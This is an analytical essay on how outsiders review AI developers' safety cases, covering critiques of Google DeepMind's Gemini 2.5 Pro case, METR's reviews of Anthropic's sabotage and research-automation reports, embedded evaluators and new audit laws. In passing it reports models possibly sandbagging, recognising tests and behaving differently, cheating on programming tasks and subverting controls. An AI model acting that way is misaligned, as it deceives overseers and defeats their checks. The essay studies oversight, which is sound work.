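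Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and that possibility is an undercutting defeater because low scores from a sandbagging model would not show that it lacked the abilities. Sandbagging would also undermine both halves of the evidence at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is stealthy enough to cause severe harm and a 20% chance that it is situationally aware enough. If these chances were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. But a model that hid one ability would probably hide the other too, so the chance of both could be close to 20%.

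#### Weigh the evidence

To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a decision-maker thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the chance that the model lacks the ability from 50% to about 90%. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, because the test is narrow or the model is sandbagging, a failure raises that chance only to about 61%.

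Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence in words rather than publishing numbers like these, because the probabilities would have been very subjective and many of the tests overlapped. They judged that the tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the particular tasks Google DeepMind had designed. But the safety case needed to show that the model lacked the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in real use, and the tests gave only weak confirmation of that. The two people who did this exercise said that it forced them to think carefully about the evidence, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

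The reviewers also checked the sources for the premises. Google DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company.

#### Build counter-cases

A decision-maker cannot tell from a long list of defeaters which ones matter most, so the team developed three counter-cases, each connecting several objections.

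In one counter-case, the reviewers argued that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested, and that nobody had ruled out sandbagging. They also doubted that watching a model's behaviour could ever provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision if nobody understands how the model works inside.

Another objection concerns human oversight. Google DeepMind had compared the model to an employee, but a model can work much faster, produce more than people can read, and make the same mistake in thousands of copies at once. The people who check its work may be tired or short of time, or may trust it too much.

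The last counter-case is that Google DeepMind relied only on evidence about its product. Aircraft and medical device makers must also show that their procedures are sound and their organisation is competent. A model could pass every test and still be dangerous if, for example, the company had no reliable way to stop staff from giving it new permissions afterwards.

A counter-case helps the developer see what would answer the objection. Google DeepMind could respond to the argument about oversight by describing who checks the model's work and how often they catch planted mistakes. The argument about behavioural tests would be harder to answer, because nobody yet knows how to prove from a model's internal workings that it lacks an ability.

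#### Judge the remaining doubt

No safety case removes all doubt, so the developer has to say how much remains and why that is acceptable. Google DeepMind listed some defeaters itself but said its case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers concluded that they could not judge how much confidence the safety case deserved until the company dealt with the defeaters.

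The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, and they applied standards from industries with decades of experience. By those standards they would probably have found serious gaps in any current AI safety case, and they acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field. The fact that they objected is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular is dangerous. Their individual objections are more useful because readers can check them.

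The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as exploratory research. If it was only research, some of the criticism is too harsh, but if the company relied on it, the criticism came too late to affect the release. Barrett and colleagues recommend, with good reason given their own experience, that reviewers ask at the start what a safety case is for.

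Closer contact would also have saved them time. They note that they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR had much closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed three of the company's arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. Two concerned sabotage, which Anthropic uses to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The other concerned the risk that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research.

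| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and models | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Non-public material | Unredacted report, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review |
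| Redactions | Small, and justified on balance | Five, mostly justified | None that Anthropic asked METR to assess |
| Main disagreement | The model might hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing | The model might recognise tests and behave differently in them | A staff survey could not rule out the risk |
| Effect of revisions | Issues fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones | METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one, expecting changes |
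| Anthropic's conclusion | METR agreed | METR agreed | METR agreed, but on other evidence |

#### October 2025

The most useful result of the October review was that Anthropic reconsidered a claim about its training. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because training that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out of its reasoning without removing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

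Reviewers who had only the finished document could not have found this mistake, because the people who wrote the document didn't know about it. But METR also had to take a lot on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but managed only one such interview.

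METR was not allowed to quote the redacted passages, but it could tell the public something about them. It confirmed that the published report marked every redaction where it occurred, and thought the hidden text would mostly have helped competitors. It recommended that Anthropic summarise two redacted comparisons, one of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Opus 4 and the other of Opus 4 with Opus 4.1. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

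#### March 2026

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers were less satisfied with the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR rated its view of this claim "Uncertain" because the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour.

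METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably more than twice its predecessor's rate, though METR says the comparison was not rigorous. None of this misbehaviour was close to catastrophic, but it suggested the assessment could miss other things.

Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems in its own experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than the original public report stated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who had read only the public report would have had no reason to make either adjustment.

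After seeing a draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised its report. METR then fully agreed with a claim it had mostly agreed with before, that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It remained uncertain about the model's ability to hide such goals. METR published a review of each version and told readers to prefer the one that covered the original report. This is good practice because it credits a developer for correcting its argument under pressure while still showing how weak the argument was at first.

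#### May 2026

Most of Anthropic's tests for automated research had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed it could.

Five of the 16 had originally said that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out in the original version of its May review that one of the five never directly said no, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

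In March METR itself had written that all five changed their answers to negative ones. Even with unusually good access, it repeated the error at first and learned about the missing answer only through further correspondence with Anthropic.

The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. The survey also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

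METR also raised an objection that no survey could resolve. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR argued that AI progress could speed up dramatically if AI systems carried out all the experiments, even with people still choosing the direction.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed anyway because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

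### What agreement means after a release

METR's March and May reviews came out after Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6, so METR could use evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model. This made METR's conclusions more likely to be right, but it also means they are not a judgement on that decision.

In its May review, METR concluded that Opus 4.6 was safe in the relevant respect but that Anthropic's argument did not show this. METR did not directly address whether Anthropic had good enough reasons when it released the model. But it said that it needed outside evidence even after reading the additional material that Anthropic shared privately, which suggests that it would not have been convinced in February.

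A quiet period after release is better evidence against some risks than others. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have noticed and boasted about it, so months without such reports are fairly good evidence that it can't. They are weaker evidence against sabotage, since a model with hidden aims might rarely act on them or might do so without anyone noticing. Even a model with a 5% chance of causing a visible incident each month would get through three months without one about 86% of the time. METR relied on this weaker kind of evidence in its March review, where it wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of uneventful public use.

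A developer also cannot use this evidence to justify a first release, because the evidence does not exist yet. If the risk is a catastrophe, waiting to see what happens exposes the public to the danger the developer was supposed to rule out.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in October 2025, but its objections were more informative than its agreement. Anthropic (2025) described the report as a pilot on which no decision under its safety policy depended. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, did not find the conclusion very surprising but thought the report set an important precedent. Readers learn little from one more endorsement when most informed readers already accept the conclusion, whereas METR's objections will still apply to stronger models.

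Late reviews can improve the next decision if the developer acts on them and does not reuse the old argument for a new model. METR stated that its May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, so the review was not a general approval of Anthropic's recent models.

### Anthropic's internal challengers

For its 2025 report, Anthropic also had a designated in-house challenger, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had access to all the information the report's writers had. It checked their facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

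The team was free to agree, unlike a devil's advocate, so both its agreement and its objections are more informative. It also knew how the company trains and monitors its models, which an outsider has to learn by asking.

However, its members work for the company whose claim they checked. Even if they are honest, they may be reluctant to say a colleague's work is inadequate, and they may share assumptions that nobody at Anthropic thinks to question.

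METR's reading of the internal critique partly made up for this. If Anthropic had ignored a serious internal objection, METR would have had a chance to notice and say so. But METR received the critique near the start of its own work, which may have steered it towards the same issues. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own judgement on the main questions before they read anyone else's. METR could follow this advice by writing its first list of objections before opening the internal review.

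Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that drafting the report and working with both review teams led to substantial changes. They revised their account of how sabotage might happen, and Anthropic changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They do not say which team prompted which change, so readers cannot tell how much the internal reviewers achieved alone. They rejected some of the reviewers' concerns and published without waiting for everyone to agree. Publishing the reviews alongside the report let readers see that disagreement remained.

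### The developer's framing

A critic of these reviews could object that the developer chooses the questions the reviewer answers. Anthropic divided sabotage into nine routes in 2025 and eight in 2026, and METR mostly rated the argument for each route in turn. If the list omits the most dangerous route, a reviewer can approve every argument and still be wrong about the overall risk.

METR sometimes went beyond the list. In March it pointed out that Anthropic had assumed that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards, but had not listed this among the conditions its conclusion depended on. Its objection in May about faster research without full automation also challenged the question itself. So reviewers can notice when an argument is badly framed, especially when they know the subject well. But METR agreed both times that low risk on every listed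 route meant low risk overall, and it did not publish an alternative list that readers could use to check that judgement.

The choice of which parts to review also matters. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and now judged its past risk in this area less favourably. A careful reader of the written argument would probably have missed the gap too, but a reviewer who was free to ask questions could have requested proof that the filters were running, much as METR had asked about training pressure.

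METR distinguishes a review from an independent assessment. In a review, the developer presents its argument and evidence, and the outsider criticises them. In an assessment, the outsider builds its own case that the risk is high or low, and may start from different threats and use different methods. METR (2026) made an assessment of this kind in its Frontier Risk Report, over which the companies had no editorial control. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the March and May reviews but did not use it.

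An assessment avoids the developer's framing but is harder to do well, because the outsider has to find out what the developer already knows and may overlook a risk that only an insider would think of. A review requires the developer to commit to specific claims, which makes it harder to change the argument when someone finds a flaw. Barrett and colleagues partly combined the two by mapping out the risks themselves before comparing their map with Google DeepMind's argument. This added work to their review, but mapping the risks independently is probably the best use of a reviewer's first week, because it is hard to think of a missing risk after spending a month with somebody else's list.

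### How much expert readers miss

Medical journals have tested how well experts find mistakes in a written argument. Editors or researchers insert errors into a paper, send it to the people who normally review such papers, and count the errors they report.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in which 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, were sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the other two. Short training courses helped only slightly. Reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper found fewer errors than those who did, so an approving review may partly reflect errors the reviewer missed.

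Other experiments had similar results. In one, 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* missed about two thirds of the ten major errors in a paper they received. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites another study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

Counts like these can make reviewers look worse than they are. One of the *BMJ* reviewers wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. The researchers would have counted the remaining errors as missed, but his review gave the editors enough to decide whether to publish. A reviewer of a safety case can also stop early if one defeater is enough to block a release, though the case will need another review after the developer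 fixes the problem.

Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* trial, and never raises a false alarm. If the chance of a flaw was 30% before the review, it is still about 23% after the reviewer finds nothing. Six such reviewers working independently would find the flaw 88% of the time, and if none of them found one, the chance would fall to about 5%. But real reviewers tend to notice the same things. In the *BMJ* trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its patients had not been fairly randomized, while most of the other errors went unnoticed by most reviewers.

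METR probably does better than a journal's reviewers, who are usually unpaid and spend a few hours on a paper. It worked on each report for weeks and could question the people who wrote it. But a risk report depends on evidence that may exist only inside the company, and a reviewer cannot spot a contradiction between the text and a record they have never seen. METR's mistake in March about the survey is a small example of this.

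Nobody has measured how many errors METR or the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case would find. A developer could test a reviewer by planting a few errors in a draft of its argument, as it could with a red team. It would have to keep a sealed list of the planted errors and reveal them before anyone relied on the draft. The reviewer would spend some time on the planted errors, but that seems reasonable when the decision depends on what the reviewer did not find.

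## Who may appoint a substitute, and whom it answers to

Anyone may criticise a published safety case, but someone must grant a challenger the right to read the developer's private records or to get an answer before a release. Planting errors in a draft can test whether a reviewer is competent, but it cannot settle who should choose the reviewer or what happens to the findings.

The argument for granting that right has three premises, all open to objection. The first is that a capable opponent should challenge any safety claim on which many lives depend. The second is that the claim has no such opponent when the responsible agency is absent. The third is that another body can provide one without taking over the agency's power to decide.

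### Experts, elections and the choice of challenger

A regulator with good scientists might not need an opponent, which is a fair objection to any rule that every claim must have one. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration reanalyse a drug company's trial data themselves, and the agency assigns nobody to argue against the drug. But the agency can demand the data and refuse approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can do neither, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the center describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. An expert regulator makes a substitute unnecessary only if the regulator exists and has examined the claim.

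A harder objection to answer is that an elected government's silence may be a policy. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside checks. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president described the approach as "self-policing". If his elected administration has decided that companies should police themselves, an unelected substitute such as METR has no obvious right to try to overturn that decision.

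Like the proposed science court, a substitute can dispute the facts while leaving officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. Declining to regulate a model does not make it less dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar distinction, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr thought that a technical expert's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

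For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. If everyone in the United States bore that risk, about 34,000 would die each year. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that instead limits the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people to one in ten million a year. No test of a model can show which limit is right. A substitute should therefore take its limit from a law or the developer's own policy, and argue about whether the system meets it.

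When no law sets a limit, a challenger who adopts the developer's limit lets the company decide how much risk other people will bear. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over that decision. Only a legislature can correct this, though a challenger can point it out.

Whoever picks the challenger may also shape the result, as the energy secretary could when he chose all five members of the Climate Working Group. A developer that picks its own reviewer could do the same. No selection method removes this problem, but different people can write the qualifications, choose the challenger and pay the bill. The harm is also limited because the challenger cannot approve or block a release, though a badly chosen one can still waste a month or mislead the agency.

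The argument therefore supports giving the challenger a right to see the evidence, object and get an answer, but not a veto, which would make the challenger a regulator that no legislature had created.

### Five conditions of legitimacy

Someone with authority should appoint the substitute. The substitute should be independent of the people whose claim it contests and have access to the evidence. It should be accountable to someone who can replace it for careless work or leaking secrets, but not merely for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Whoever decides on the claim should have a duty to reply.

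An arrangement can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. The lawyers appointed in the IRS case had authority but little freedom, while the former judges who volunteered had freedom but little authority.

The table applies the conditions to several arrangements for AI. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the EU's scientific panel of experts advises the AI Office.

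| Arrangement | Who appoints | Independence | Access | Accountability | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in each other, and no pay tied to the result | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | The auditor must disclose its staff, methods and conflicts | None, though the state can sue over a violation |
| White House accord | The developer | The auditor or evaluator must be "independent" | Left to each company | Reports to a committee of the company's board | The committee must see that the company fixes problems |
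| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR discloses the limits of its work | None stated |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI may redact secrets, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Selected models, records and staff | Apollo discloses the limits of its work | None stated |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | No ties to AI providers | Through the Commission's demands for documents | Answers to the Commission | The Commission may act on a warning but need not |

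### Laws that provide for outside reviewers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

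Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer hires an auditor each year to check whether the developer has complied with its duties on catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident. One duty is to follow a safety framework that the developer itself writes, so an auditor could approve a developer that fully complies with a weak framework.

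However, the same section of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes the whole section seriously would therefore have to ask whether the developer's published safety claims are misleading, which comes close to contesting them. The developer has a defence if it made a mistaken statement reasonably and in good faith. Another weakness is that a company could release several models between annual audits.

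California has made outside assessment voluntary. State Senator Jerry McNerney sponsored Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From January 2027, the state will set requirements for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. McNerney said in a statement from his office that California was assessing the risks of AI because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do it. His description of Washington is close to the definition of an absent advocate.

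Newsom signed a second bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version covered only audits required by state law, according to a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature. Under that definition, an SB 813 assessment would not count, because no developer has to get one. California can now say who is qualified to challenge a developer, but neither law requires developers to undergo such a challenge.

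The White House accord commits each signatory to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so they will help decide how they are audited.

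The EU's scientific panel has the strongest public authority of the group. The AI Act requires the Commission to choose experts who are independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and can ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel can prompt an inquiry the AI Office had not planned, but it cannot force the office to open one.

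### Who pays the challenger

The Illinois act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result. But it does not stop the developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a large contract a reason to be lenient.

Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of approving a developer that deserves to fail. If the developer could try three auditors independently and publish only the best report, it would get an approval about 66% of the time. The Illinois act makes this difficult by requiring the developer to publish an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with any permitted redactions. The developer can still ask several firms beforehand how strictly they interpret the law.

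Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. People who moved between an AI company and an auditing job, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. They also want governments to back an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

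Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that examine AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows. But the proposals would also constrain their employers, which makes this conflict of interest less worrying.

METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and, as Hatheway mentions, computing credits. Refusing fees protects METR from one kind of pressure, but a developer can still deny it access to the next model. METR admits that it sometimes leaves out unflattering claims, partly to preserve good relations, which suggests that this pressure is real.

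Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Equity and financial dependence are easy to check. Operational independence is harder for a team that works inside the company, because it needs the company's permission to enter the building and log in.

Goodfire, one of four organisations that OpenAI chose as outside assessors in November 2026, has a more obvious conflict. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work can be useful,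 but that does not make it a substitute for an absent public body.

Hatheway suggests a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computing equipment and funding from governments and charities. These institutes would not need developers as clients, but they would still need access to their models. A government that wanted less scrutiny could also cut the institutes' grants.

### What embedded evaluators may see

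In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch some dangers. A model might cause harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the Hugging Face incident involved models OpenAI was still testing.

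The two companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that as late as October 5 both wanted strict editorial control because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8.

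A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

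Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic had recently disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters in that area, so readers have particular reason to want an uncensored review.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces narrower arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for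 its behaviour.

OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management might well decide to say nothing. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

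Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. An outsider who could read them might have connected the warning signs that OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face breach. If that outsider could speak only to approved staff, those staff would have had to include people who knew about the signs.

OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the arrangement, partly because OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is fair when judged against Altman's promise. Still, Apollo's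 right to explain its limits is useful, because readers can discount a conclusion if they know which evidence the evaluator never saw.

Brundage and colleagues describe such differences using four levels of assurance. They recommend starting at the lowest, which matches the best current practice. At the next level, an auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think nobody can yet reach the upper two levels, so even a very good embedded evaluator has to take some things on trust.

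### Who has to answer

An Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the report as the act allows before publishing it and sending it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may redact what it shows them too. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue without having seen the most important passages.

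Only the attorney general can enforce the act in court; private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the attorney general declines to act, an auditor's finding may have no legal consequence. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the act does not require the developer to accept them or explain a refusal.

The act's protection for employees also has a gap. A developer may not punish a safety employee for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, the state agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include the auditor. An employee who reported the danger to the auditor would have to look for protection elsewhere in the law. The legislature could fix this by adding the auditor to the list.

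The White House accord comes closer to requiring a response, because an independent committee of each company's board must receive the evaluator's reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. But the committee answers to the company, the agreement is voluntary, and the public may never learn what the committee did.

A public official who does appear has much stronger tools than an embedded evaluator. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and its staff to answer questions under oath, while an embedded evaluator gets only what the company has agreed to provide.

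### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An internal body at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could get an outsider to challenge the company. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust may request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition. He thinks it should at least request one next time.

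Formally, the Trust can only ask, though a company would find it awkward to refuse people who can replace its board. Anthropic arranged the reviews by METR and SecureBio itself, so they are not examples of the Trust using this power. The August report would have been a good occasion to use it, since the report disclosed several failures that the company had been slow to notice.

A review that the Trust requested would be more independent if the trustees also chose the reviewer, set the questions and received the findings before management could edit them. The trustees could then demand a response from the directors. But the public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them, so the Trust cannot give the review public authority.

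### Borrowed safety terms

Words such as "audit" and "safety case" reassure people partly because of what they mean in older industries. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed terms including "safety cases" and "red-teaming" and redefined them in ways that undermine the methods behind them. In nuclear power, regulators and elected representatives helped decide how much risk was acceptable. An AI developer can set its own risk limit, write the argument that its model stays within that limit, and choose who reads the argument. People who hear that an outsider has reviewed the safety case may imagine a much stricter process.

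The November announcement gives this criticism some support. OpenAI uses the term "embedded assessors" both for a team that will publish two reports on its models' behaviour and for a firm whose main readers are OpenAI's own staff. But borrowed terms can also help critics, as when outsiders held Google DeepMind's safety case to the standards of older industries. They would have had less basis for criticism if the company had published only a general assurance that its model was safe.

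### An imagined appeal

Suppose Congress requires companies to get an agency's approval before they release very capable models. The agency tests one and finds that people with no biology training can bypass the model's safeguards and get serious help making a pathogen. It blocks the release, and the developer asks a federal appeals court to overturn the order. Then a new president appoints a new agency head, who tells the court that the agency will not defend the order.

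The new head could also withdraw the order, which would probably end the case. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, and it must explain more fully if the new position contradicts its earlier findings of fact. But someone would have to sue to enforce that rule, and a person who only fears a future epidemic would struggle to show a specific enough injury. If the new head leaves the order in force, the developer still cannot release its model, so the court still has a dispute to decide.

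The court could then appoint an amicus to argue that the order was lawful. The amicus would have to defend the agency's reasoning, because under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave. If the agency issued the order because the safeguards failed, the amicus could not defend it by arguing that the developer might fail to protect the model from theft.

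A state or a public health group might also intervene. Congress could copy a law that applies to appeals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which lets an intervenor keep defending an order whatever the US attorney general does. In 2017, for example, the communications commission, under new leadership, stopped defending its limits on the price of in-state calls from prisons. Prisoners' families and their supporters, who had already intervened, defended the limits instead. They lost, and the court saw no reason to defer to legal views that the commission had abandoned. Judges might likewise give less weight to a safety finding that the agency no longer defends.

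Appeals courts normally decide such cases on the evidence the agency already had, so nobody could test the model for the appeal. The judges could send the case back for more tests, but the agency head who opposes the order would then be in charge of those tests. Outside testers therefore need to test the model before the agency first decides. The law could give them 30 days with the model and require the agency to put their complete results in the record. An evaluator already embedded at the developer might know more, but Congress would have to override any contract that kept the evaluator from handing over its evidence.

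The appointed lawyer would probably work for free, as lawyers appointed by the Supreme Court usually do. Biologists and computing time cost much more. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its act, and Congress could pay for outside tests in the same way. If a fund needed $20 million a year from five developers, each would pay $4 million, or less than 1% of the revenue at which the Illinois duties begin. The agency head should not control the fund, and Congress would have to avoid a rule like the one in nuclear licensing that bans paying opponents.

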